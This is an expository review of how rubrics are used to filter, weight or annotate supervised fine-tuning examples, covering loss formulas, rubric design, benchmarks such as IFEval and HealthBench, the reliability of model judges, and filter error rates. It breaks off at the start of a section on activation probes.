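# Using explicit criteria to filter, weight or explain training examples in supervised fine-tuning

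## What supervised fine-tuning learns from, and what a rubric adds

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and train a language model to imitate the answers. SFT usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It often precedes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward steers it towards better ones. SFT has no measure of quality, so the model learns to imitate the example answers whether they are good or bad. Researchers address this with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. They adopted rubrics from education, where teachers use them for marking, and use them to decide which examples go into fine-tuning, how much each example counts, and whether to include an explanation with the answer.

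### The loss

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the effect of SFT with the question "What is the capital of France?" A model that has only been pretrained may continue the pattern with another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt *x* and the part of the answer already written, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, and the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

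$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ is the model's adjustable parameters. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The middle token, the least probable, contributes 0.69 of that loss. Training adjusts θ to raise these probabilities, which lowers the loss. Developers mask the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the prompt serves only as context and the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users ask.

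For a dataset of *N* examples the loss is the average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

No term in this sum depends on whether an answer is correct, relevant or complete, and every example has the same weight, 1/*N*. Many training programs average over tokens instead, which gives longer answers more weight regardless of their quality. If a worked solution contains an error, training pushes the model to reproduce the error as well as the correct steps.

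Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, measured the damage from training on corrupted solutions. They used a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They identified six kinds of error in the model's failures, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, and wrote a program to plant them in the solutions. They varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong, which gave 361 training sets including the clean one. After training on clean solutions, the model solved 43.61% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. Across the training sets in which every solution was corrupted, the average was 13.80%. That average includes fairly mild corruption. In the worst single case, accuracy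 fell by 43.57 points, to almost zero.

The same is true of facts. In an experiment reported in *DATE-LM* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deliberately falsified facts did not improve its accuracy and made it give the false answers far more often.

It is less clear how many bad examples a dataset can tolerate. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that performance and safety dropped dramatically when only 10% of the data was incorrect. However, the model was GPT-4o, which already gave near-perfect answers in the domains tested, so fine-tuning could improve it only slightly but could make it much worse. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, a small model's performance declined steadily as the share of errors grew. Reinforcement learning on clean problems afterwards brought accuracy back to about 60% at every level of corruption, but this relied on final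 answers that a program could check. Flaws in SFT data probably matter most where SFT is the last stage of training, or where the task is open-ended and a program can't check the answers.

### What counts as a rubric

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in ordinary language, that an evaluator can check one by one. They sort evaluation schemes by how finely each one divides up quality.

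The coarsest scheme is a single overall grade. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a judge, meaning a language model that grades examples. ChatGPT graded the 52,002 examples in the Alpaca dataset for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and only the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 were used for training. A single grade is easy to produce and apply, but a 3 doesn't show what was wrong with the example. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat such grades as a forerunner of rubrics and use the word "rubric" mainly for more detailed schemes.

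A second design grades several dimensions separately. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, grades six dimensions from 1 to 5. Level 4 requires everything that level 3 requires, and certain critical errors force a 1 whatever else the assistant did well. Graded levels can separate an adequate answer from an excellent one, but the judge has to assess matters of degree. Some conversations also offer little to grade, and a dimension gets a 4 by default when the case is routine.

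The finest division is into yes-or-no criteria. "Does the letter stay under 200 words?" is one, and a program can check it. "Is the tone formal?" is another, and it needs a judge. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, use both sorts, with a separate list for each prompt and a weight on each criterion. If *b* is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the criterion's weight, the rubric score is

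$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j b_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For example, a rubric for job application letters might have three criteria: the letter is under 200 words (weight 2), mentions the applicant's degree (weight 3) and has a formal tone (weight 1). A letter that misses only the tone scores 5/6, or 0.83, and one that misses only the degree scores 3/6, or 0.5. The score is again a single number, but it comes with a list of the unmet criteria.

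Some rubrics also deduct points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that criteria in OpenAI's HealthBench carry between −10 and 10 points, and that an answer loses points for undesirable behaviour. The score's denominator counts only the positive points, so a harmful answer can score below zero. The reliability of all these scores depends on how well the criteria are worded and how accurately the judge applies them.

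### Three places where criteria enter the loss

Give each example a factor *a* of its own, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i a_i}\sum_i a_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Plain SFT sets every factor to 1. The simplest way to use a rubric is to keep or drop each example by setting its factor to 1 if its rubric score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues apply this to several candidate answers per prompt, keeping the best answer if it reaches the threshold and discarding the prompt if none does.

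A rubric can also weight examples so that some count more than others. An example's gradient is three times as large with a weight of 0.9 as with a weight of 0.3. Dropping a bad example is the extreme case of weighting. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes explicit that dropping amounts to a weight of zero, while ordinary SFT corresponds to a reward of +1 for every example.

The remaining use leaves the factors alone and changes the text. Developers add a rationale *r*, which states why the answer is right or which principle it follows, and train on both. If the rationale comes first, the loss for one example splits into two parts:

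$$-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

When the rationale comes before the answer, the model learns to write the rationale and then an answer that follows from it. If the rationale comes after the answer, the loss on the answer is the same as in plain SFT, and training on the rationale can affect later answers only through shared parameters.

Dropping or weighting examples trains the model on the answers that the criteria favour, but not on the criteria themselves. Neither method can supply a kind of answer that the pool lacks. Both also treat each answer as a whole, so when an answer that fails one of ten criteria stays in the training set, the model learns its faulty sentence along with the good ones. A rationale can put a criterion into words, but the model learns to imitate it like any other training text, so it will learn mistaken rationales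 too.

### Following instructions and giving answers people prefer

"Instruction following" has two meanings in this literature. The narrow one is meeting a prompt's explicit requirements, such as writing three paragraphs, using no commas, or naming only films released before 1990. The loose one is giving answers that people, or a judge standing in for them, prefer overall. A thorough, well-written answer can follow instructions in the loose sense but not the narrow one, for example if it has four paragraphs when the prompt asked for three.

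Studies often claim that models follow instructions better in the narrow sense of obeying constraints, when they have measured only the general quality of the answers. In the AlpaGasus study, Chen and colleagues based their claim of "better instruction-following models" mainly on higher ratings from GPT-4, which scored answers from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe MT-Bench as a test of conversation and instruction following, although they built it to capture human preference. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, objected that the usual evaluations graded helpfulness, relevance and depth but overlooked the constraints inside the instructions.

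Scores for meeting explicit requirements and for overall preference can rise together, or one can rise while the other falls. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports both for successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After SFT, the model scored 72.8 on IFEval, which tests explicit requirements, and 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests overall preference. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the scores to 81.1 and 33.5. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only meeting constraints, the IFEval score rose to 92.2 and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 21.3.

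In one extreme case, the prompt set a problem about flower prices and asked for certain keywords, and the model replied by repeating the keywords. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, with IFEval at 86.1. Because this was reinforcement learning, we can infer little about SFT from the sizes of these shifts, but they do show that one kind of score can't stand in for the other.

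*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on selected subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset still gave better results on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The paper suggests that instruction following depends more on the breadth of the data than on the quality of each example. That is plausible, but the full dataset is also larger, so this result alone cannot show whether selection picked the wrong examples or too few.

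### The tests

Six tests recur in the research on this subject. IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tests only requirements that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of sentences. Its 25 kinds of requirement soon became training targets, so Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from new kinds to test whether models' skill carries over to them. Often it carries over only in part. For example, Li and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 94.2 on IFEval and 61.2 on IFBench.

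Code cannot check most of what users ask for, including style and much of content. FollowBench tests some of these requirements but relies on a judge for its open-ended items. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a judge throughout, which gives an overall verdict. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to be detailed. The paper's corrected version, which estimates the result for answers of equal length, narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. HealthBench also uses a judge, but it decides on one criterion at a time, as described in *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

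| Test | Material | Scorer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts, 25 kinds of requirement | Code | Explicit requirements |
| IFBench | 300 prompts, 58 further kinds | Code | Explicit requirements of unfamiliar kinds |
| FollowBench | 820 instructions with one to five added constraints | Code or a model judge, depending on the task | Explicit requirements, including style and situation |
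| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions | Model judge comparing two answers | Overall preference |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | Model judge | Overall preference |
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians | Model judge, one call per criterion | Quality of health answers |

Even a score computed by code needs careful interpretation. Two studies that each report "IFEval accuracy" may not be reporting the same quantity, because IFEval produces four scores. The prompt-level score counts a prompt only if the answer meets all its requirements, while the instruction-level score counts each requirement separately, and both have a strict and a loose version. The loose version ignores, for instance, an opening line such as "Sure, here it is", but it sometimes passes an answer that broke a word limit. For the same GPT-4 answers in 2023, Zhou and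 colleagues obtained 76.89% on the strictest score and 85.37% on the most lenient.

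## Writing the criteria

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old, in at most 120 words and without the word "scatter". Before a developer can use a rubric to filter or weight answers to this prompt, someone has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts and how to check it.

### A rubric for one prompt

A rubric for this prompt could have five criteria:

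| Criterion | Weight | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Has at most 120 words | 3 | Code |
| Does not contain the word "scatter" | 3 | Code |
| Explains that air sends blue light in all directions more than red light | 5 | Judge |
| Uses words that a ten-year-old would know | 2 | Judge |
| Compares the process to something from everyday life | 1 | Judge |

The weights add up to 14. Code can check the length and the banned word, which together carry 6 points, but the author has to decide whether the ban covers "scattered". A search for the letters "scatter" will reject it, while a search for the whole word will let it through. The remaining criteria need a judge. A program can't check for the usual explanation of the blue sky by searching for its obvious keyword, because the prompt bans that word. A word list could roughly check the vocabulary, but it would also reject an answer that introduces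 a hard word and explains it.

The criterion about the cause states the physics, so the judge only has to compare the answer with it. If the criterion were "gives the correct cause", the score would depend on whether the judge knew the cause. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) follow the same principle in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where someone without specialist knowledge should be able to check every rubric item on its own.

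This answer meets all five criteria in 59 words:

> Sunlight is a mix of all the colours of the rainbow. As it comes through the air, it bumps into tiny bits of gas. Red light mostly carries straight on, but blue light bounces off in every direction. So wherever you look in the sky, some blue light reaches your eyes.

If the answer said "the air scatters blue light" instead of "blue light bounces off", and the ban covers that form of the word, it would lose 3 points and score 11/14, or 0.79. An answer that claims, in simple words, that the sky reflects the sea like a giant mirror would lose only the 5 points for the cause and score 9/14, or 0.64.

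At a threshold of 0.6, which Li and colleagues used with RubricHub, both answers would enter the training set, because points on some criteria offset failures on others. At a threshold of 0.8, an answer must meet the three heaviest criteria and can miss at most one of the two lighter ones. The developer could also drop any answer that fails a code-checked item, whatever its score. That is safer if the aim is to teach the model to meet explicit requirements.

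### One rubric for all prompts, or one for each

A general rubric takes little work because someone writes it only once. Gunjal and colleagues tested one with four criteria: the answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful. They used it as the reward in reinforcement learning on medical and science questions, and it did worse than rubrics of 7 to 20 items written for each question. They attribute this to general criteria missing the requirements and common mistakes particular to a question. In the blue-sky case, an answer of 130 words that uses "scatter" could satisfy all four general criteria.

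*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also supports prompt-specific criteria. Its method compares pairs of answers during training and turns their differences into new criteria for that prompt. The method beat a set of universal requirements on every benchmark. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) mentions an intermediate design that clustered HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria into a shared set of 29.

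The case for separate rubrics is strong for instruction following in the narrow sense, even without these experiments, because each prompt has different requirements.

### Yes-or-no or graded items

Most of the rubrics in this section use yes-or-no items, mainly because judges apply them more consistently. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between model judges and people was about 20 points higher with two levels than with three, partly because a judge guessing at random is right more often with two options. Where a graded scale is unavoidable, a short one may be better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that model judges matched human grades most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on one from 0 to 10.

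An author can often turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. For example, "How simple is the vocabulary?" becomes "Does the answer contain a word that a ten-year-old would need to look up?" The drawback is that an answer with one hard word then scores the same as an answer with ten.

### Equal or unequal weights

If every criterion has the same weight, the blue-sky answer with the banned word and the answer about the sea both score 4/5, so the rubric can't distinguish a correct explanation with one slip from a false one.

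*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which the worse answer scores higher. In the first, the criteria have equal weights, and an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing beats one that correctly names Paris. In the second, three criteria overlap, so an answer earns credit three times for a single recommendation and beats a more informative one.

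Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give a mathematical account of the harm that overlap does. They treat each criterion as a voter on which of two answers is better. Let *μ* hold the average lean of each criterion towards the better answer, Σ the covariance of the criteria's errors, and *w* the weights. Under their assumptions, the probability that the weighted vote picks the worse answer is at most

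$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

For example, three criteria might each have weight 1, the same lean *m* and an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the fraction is (3*m*)²/3, or 3*m*². If the criteria are copies of one another, it is (3*m*)²/9, or *m*², the same as for a single criterion. The copies add no information, and in a longer rubric they reduce the influence of the other criteria.

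Shen and colleagues therefore lower the weight of criteria that the same answers tend to meet. They tested this with GPT-4o as the judge on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 70.0% of pairs with equal weights, 72.4% with weights that a model had assigned and 73.3% with the correlation-aware weights. The last difference is only about three pairs out of 350, but the three weightings ranked in the same order with a second judge and on a second test with more than 10,000 pairs.

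Yang and colleagues derive weights from comparisons instead. A model compares two criteria at a time and picks the one that matters more for the prompt. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two results agree. The results go into a table of ratios, where a more important criterion gets, say, 2 against a less important one, and two equal criteria get 1. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector. Their ratios match the table exactly if the comparisons are consistent, and approximately if they aren't. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them.

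For the blue-sky rubric, this takes 20 queries. Suppose the model ranks the cause first, then length and the banned word equally, then vocabulary, then the everyday comparison. With a ratio of 2 and a total of 14, the weights are about 4.6, 3.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, close to the hand-set 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

Averaged over six tests, equal weights picked the preferred answer about 73.0% of the time, weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly 73.2%, and weights from comparisons 75.7%. The largest gain, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on a test of precise instruction following. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the tolerance for inconsistency separately for each test, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

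It is less clear that better weights produce better models. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the range of criteria mattered more than their weights. Yang and colleagues found that weighting helped. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 37.7% with their weights and 33.8% with equal ones. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, where every change in the score changes the reward. When developers use a rubric to filter SFT data, weights matter only if they change which answers pass the threshold or rank highest.

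### From a prompt to a rubric

People can write rubrics well but slowly. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that it took 262 physicians to write HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Developers who want rubrics for a large training set mostly have a model write them.

A model that sees only the prompt writes poor rubrics. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of JudgeBench pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. When the model writing the rubrics also saw sample answers, the figure rose to 66.8%. With Llama 3.1 405B, the same three conditions gave 57.4%, 41.5% and 56.0%, so adding sample answers recovered most of the loss but did not improve on using no rubric.

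Comparisons of machine-written and human-written rubrics give mixed results. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges do persistently worse with rubrics they write themselves than with human ones, and that extra computation does not close the gap. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a difference of roughly 27 points in accuracy. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, however, models trained with human rubrics scored 34.8%, while models trained with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the machine had a reference answer to work from and 32.0% when it did not. A good reference answer apparently supplies much of the knowledge that an expert would have put into the rubric.

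RubricHub applies this approach at a large scale. Li and colleagues collected about 110,000 prompts. Medicine and science each make up 27.1% of them, instruction following 20.9% and writing 15.9%, and the rest are general chat. They then produced a rubric for each prompt in three steps.

A model drafts 3 to 25 criteria from the prompt, a reference answer and a set of principles, and gives each criterion a weight from 0 to 10. The principles require, among other things, that each criterion tests one thing, does not overlap with the others, and refers to something observable in the answer. Together, the criteria must cover what the prompt states and what it implies.

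Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft criteria for the same prompt, because any one model misses some. A model then combines the drafts, with instructions to merge two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing and to keep the higher weight. For example, "check spelling" and "check grammar" stay separate.

**Adding harder criteria.** A model examines two of the highest-scoring answers, identifies what makes an excellent answer exceptional, and adds criteria for it. For example, it might supplement "Is the code correct?" with a criterion that tests a particular edge case and the program's running time. The added criteria are meant to keep strong models from getting full marks. Even the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averages about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

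Li and colleagues measured the contribution of each step on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, another medical test:

| Procedure | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation by one model | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With merged drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria (full procedure) | 66.2 | 79.5 |

These scores were measured after reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward, so they do not show how much the better rubrics would improve SFT. The gains are also smaller than the effect of changing the judge. Replacing the judge with a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 60.3, a bigger loss than going back to direct generation.

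The published samples show some weaknesses. One prompt comes from a patient whose foot turns red after ankle surgery. Its rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points, and four of them, worth 38 points, reward the same explanation, that gravity makes blood pool in the foot. The cautious merging rule lets such near-duplicates through. The last five criteria, worth 42 points, look like products of the final step. They require the exact phrases "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a specific disclaimer and heading, and a numbered list with bold headings, none of which the patient asked for. An SFT set chosen with these criteria would favour answers that resemble the reference answers in style.

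RubricHub's sample for instruction following is closer to the blue-sky rubric. The prompt poses a simple arithmetic problem about software packages and requires at least five placeholders in square brackets, at least two uses of the letter g and no commas. Code checks these three requirements, a judge checks whether the answer addresses the question, and each item is worth 10 points. An answer that meets the three formal requirements but ignores the question still scores 0.75. The blue-sky rubric gives the correct cause the largest weight to avoid this problem.

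### Rewards only, or penalties too

The blue-sky rubric also has a gap, because an answer could give the correct cause, add that blue is the heaviest colour, and still score 14/14. *Rubricon* (2026) finds such gaps by having a model write a deliberately weak answer that satisfies the rubric. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric then lists what is wrong with the answer, and another model turns the valid complaints into new criteria, leaving out those that concern only this answer.

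One remedy is to deduct points for false statements. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, argues that with positive criteria alone, an answer gets credit for its correct parts but loses no points for the harm its errors do. *ARES* (2026), which generates rubrics for reinforcement learning, requires both positive and negative criteria in every rubric.

Li and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning, found that adding penalties to the criteria made their model worse. Its HealthBench score fell from 66.2 with only positive criteria to 63.2 with penalties. Its LLMEval-Med score fell from 75.3 to 74.2, although the paper elsewhere gives 79.5 for what seems to be the same positive-only model. Gunjal and colleagues found no effect, with their model scoring 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubric listed pitfalls.

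Li and colleagues blame the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. Under their instructions, the judge must mark an accurate answer as not meeting the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information", even though that result counts in the answer's favour. Gunjal and colleagues suggest another cause: writing a useful penalty requires anticipating the mistakes that models will make, and models are poor at this. In *Beyond Fluency*, by contrast, the penalties record errors that particular models had already made. The evidence therefore counts mainly against penalties that one model writes in advance and another applies.

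The author can often avoid the problem by rewording the criterion. Deducting 3 points for "scatter" and awarding 3 points for its absence rank all answers identically, since the two scores always differ by 3. A program can handle either version, but a judge is more likely to get the positive one right. A sixth, positively worded criterion could also close the gap in the blue-sky rubric: "Everything the answer says about light is true."

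### General rules that do not repeat one another

Writing a separate rubric for each text makes little sense when the pool consists of a million web texts, most of which do not answer any prompt. A general set of rules is more practical, but several of the rules may measure the same thing. *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the makers of RubricHub) presents a way to choose rules that overlap as little as possible.

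They first had GPT-4 write 50 candidate rules from a description of the task and the data, and revised these by hand. Llama3-8B-Instruct then scored a random batch of 10,000 texts from 0 to 1 under every rule. This gives each rule a list of 10,000 scores. If two rules produce lists that rise and fall together, they are redundant for this data, however different their wording. For a set of *r* rules with pairwise correlations *C*, the overall redundancy is

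$$\rho = \frac{1}{r}\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2}$$

Two rules with a correlation of 0.9 have a ρ of 0.64, and two with a correlation of 0.1 have a ρ of 0.07.

Finding the least redundant set of 10 among 50 exactly would take too long, so they draw one at random in a way that favours variety. The method, a determinantal point process, makes a set more likely the larger the determinant of its table of similarities. For two rules with score lists *a* and *b*, that determinant is

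$$\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2 - (a\cdot b)^2$$

The determinant is zero when two rules' lists of scores are proportional, so the method almost never picks both rules. It also grows as the scores get larger, which gives some advantage to rules that produce high scores.

The 10 chosen rules then score the whole pool of a million texts. Each text gets the average *v* of its ten scores, and the method samples 20,000 texts with probabilities proportional to e<sup>*v*</sup>. Li, Gao and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on the selections for film reviews and medicine, and Llama3-8B for mathematics and code. They compared the results with random selection, with a single overall grade from the same judge, and with the four fixed rules of an earlier method, QuRating:

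| Selection | Film reviews | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.5 | 26.2 | 38.2 | 45.4 |
| Random | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Single overall grade | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Four fixed rules | 47.7 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
| Ten uncorrelated rules | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

The uncorrelated rules scored highest in every column, 1.9 to 2.7 points above the single grade. Ten randomly chosen rules did worse than the uncorrelated rules, as did all 50 together. The four fixed rules scored below the single grade in every column, so explicit rules alone were not enough to improve on it.

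A separate experiment supports the idea that redundancy is harmful. Five people rated 300 examples from each field, and less redundant sets of rules came closer to their ratings. *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used GPT-4's comparisons of 50 examples instead. In the newer experiment, the error grew with very few or very many rules, which is why the researchers settled on 10.

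The training results need more caution. Under the sampling formula, a text with a perfect average is only 2.7 times as likely to enter the training set as a text with an average of zero. The selected texts should therefore look much like a random sample, so it is hard to explain why training on them beat training on a random sample by up to ten points. In medicine, scores on two of the three tests stayed within two points of the 25% expected from guessing. The study also trained on web texts rather than prompts with answers, and none of its tests measured instruction following.

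## Scoring examples with a model judge and checking the scores

Once a prompt has a rubric, the developer needs a verdict on every criterion for every candidate answer. A program or a model judge gives these verdicts. People then label a sample of the same answers on the same criteria to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

### From verdicts to a score

In RubricHub, Li and colleagues send each criterion to one of two checkers. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a criterion *c*, the verdict is

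$$b_j = \begin{cases}\text{code}(x,y,c_j) & \text{if a program can check } c_j\\ \text{judge}(x,y,c_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, with each of these verdicts counted as 1 or 0. The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the criterion's weight. The 59-word answer about the sky should score 14/14. If the judge wrongly fails it on the cause, it scores 9/14, or 0.64, and falls below a threshold of 0.8. If the judge wrongly fails it only on the everyday comparison, it scores 13/14, or 0.93, and still passes.

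A program should check every criterion it can, because model judges make mistakes even on simple requirements. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned the requirements in IFEval into criteria and had 12 judges and a program check them. The judges agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the judge. GPT-5 reached 91%, no better than the much smaller GPT-oss-120B.

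For the other criteria, asking about each one separately has a clear advantage over asking for an overall grade. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and detail. The main analysis excluded two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. When two of the remaining judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of the overall disagreement therefore came from how judges weighed the attributes, which a rubric fixes in advance.

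Between judges who disagreed overall, however, agreement fell below the average, to 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%. Rubrics often give these criteria the most weight, so the low agreement is another reason to state the correct fact in the criterion, as the blue-sky rubric does.

Combining a judge's verdicts on separate attributes with a formula also helps. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of using the same six attributes. In one, the judge used them as a rubric to choose the better answer. In the other, a formula combined the judge's separate verdicts on each attribute, with weights fitted to reference labels. The formula matched the reference labels more often with three of four judges and was 0.07 points behind with the fourth.

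Judging each criterion separately is expensive, which gives developers a strong reason to look for cheaper judges. With 10,000 prompts, six answers to each and 20 criteria per rubric, developers have to call the judge 1.2 million times. Asking about all 20 criteria at once cuts this to 60,000 calls.

### Checking the verdicts against people

To measure the judge's error, people decide on a sample of answers and criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. The share of matching verdicts can mislead. If the answers meet 90% of the criteria, a judge that always says yes will match people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> expected by chance:

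$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Li and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with people's on 940 criteria. A judge with 7 billion parameters had a kappa of 0.58, and judges with 30, 120 and 235 billion had kappas between 0.74 and 0.80. If people and the judge each marked 60% of criteria as met, they would agree on 52% by chance. At these kappas, the 7-billion-parameter judge would agree with people on 80% of criteria, and the larger judges on 88% to 90%.

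These figures suggest that a 30-billion-parameter judge is good enough and that paying for a larger one gains little, but the same study's reinforcement learning results suggest otherwise. Replacing the 120-billion-parameter judge with the 7-billion-parameter one lowered the trained model's HealthBench score, and using the 30-billion-parameter judge instead recovered only about a third of the loss. On LLMEval-Med, models trained with either of the smaller judges scored 71.8, compared with 79.5 for the 120-billion-parameter judge. A smaller judge may do less harm in SFT, because a filter applies the judge once to fixed answers, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is a guess, since the comparison did not cover SFT.

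The sample also has to be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. If the true agreement is 90%, a sample of 200 independent verdicts estimates it to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 940 to within about 2. Errors in verdicts on the same answer are often correlated, which widens these margins. The developer should also count wrong passes and wrong failures separately, because wrong passes let bad examples into the training set and wrong failures remove good ones.

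### What the errors do to a filter

Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 20 criteria and the developer keeps only answers that pass all of them. If the errors are independent, a flawless answer passes with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The filter keeps only 36% of the flawless answers. With a judge that is right 90% of the time on each criterion, it would keep only 12%. To keep 90% of them, the judge would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each criterion.

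A threshold rejects far fewer flawless answers than the strict rule. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.8, a flawless answer still passes with up to four wrong verdicts, so the 95% judge passes it 99.7% of the time. However, answers with real faults also pass. The pass rate also changes when errors occur together. In the extreme case, the judge gets every verdict wrong on 5% of flawless answers and every verdict right on the rest, so 95% pass even under the strict rule.

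The second calculation starts from the errors of a whole filter. Two figures describe how well it rejects defective examples. Precision is the share of rejected examples that really are defective, and recall is the share of defective examples that the filter rejects. People checked the rubric filter of Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeFactory*, and found a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 91.1%. Suppose a filter with these figures runs on a pool of 1,000 examples, 300 of them defective:

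| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 273 | 40 | 313 |
| Kept | 27 | 660 | 687 |

The filter rejects 91.1% of the 300 defective examples, or about 273. These are 87.2% of its rejections, so it also rejects about 40 good examples, for a total of about 313. The defective share falls from 30% in the pool to about 4% in the training set.

A filter's precision is lower in a pool with fewer defective examples. The filter in this example rejects 5.7% of good examples. If only 50 of the 1,000 examples were defective, it would reject about 46 of them and about 54 good ones, so more than half of the examples it discarded would be good. Developers therefore need to measure precision on the pool they intend to filter.

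### Small judges and classifiers on activations

A language model can produce a verdict without writing it out. While it processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict the verdict from these activations.

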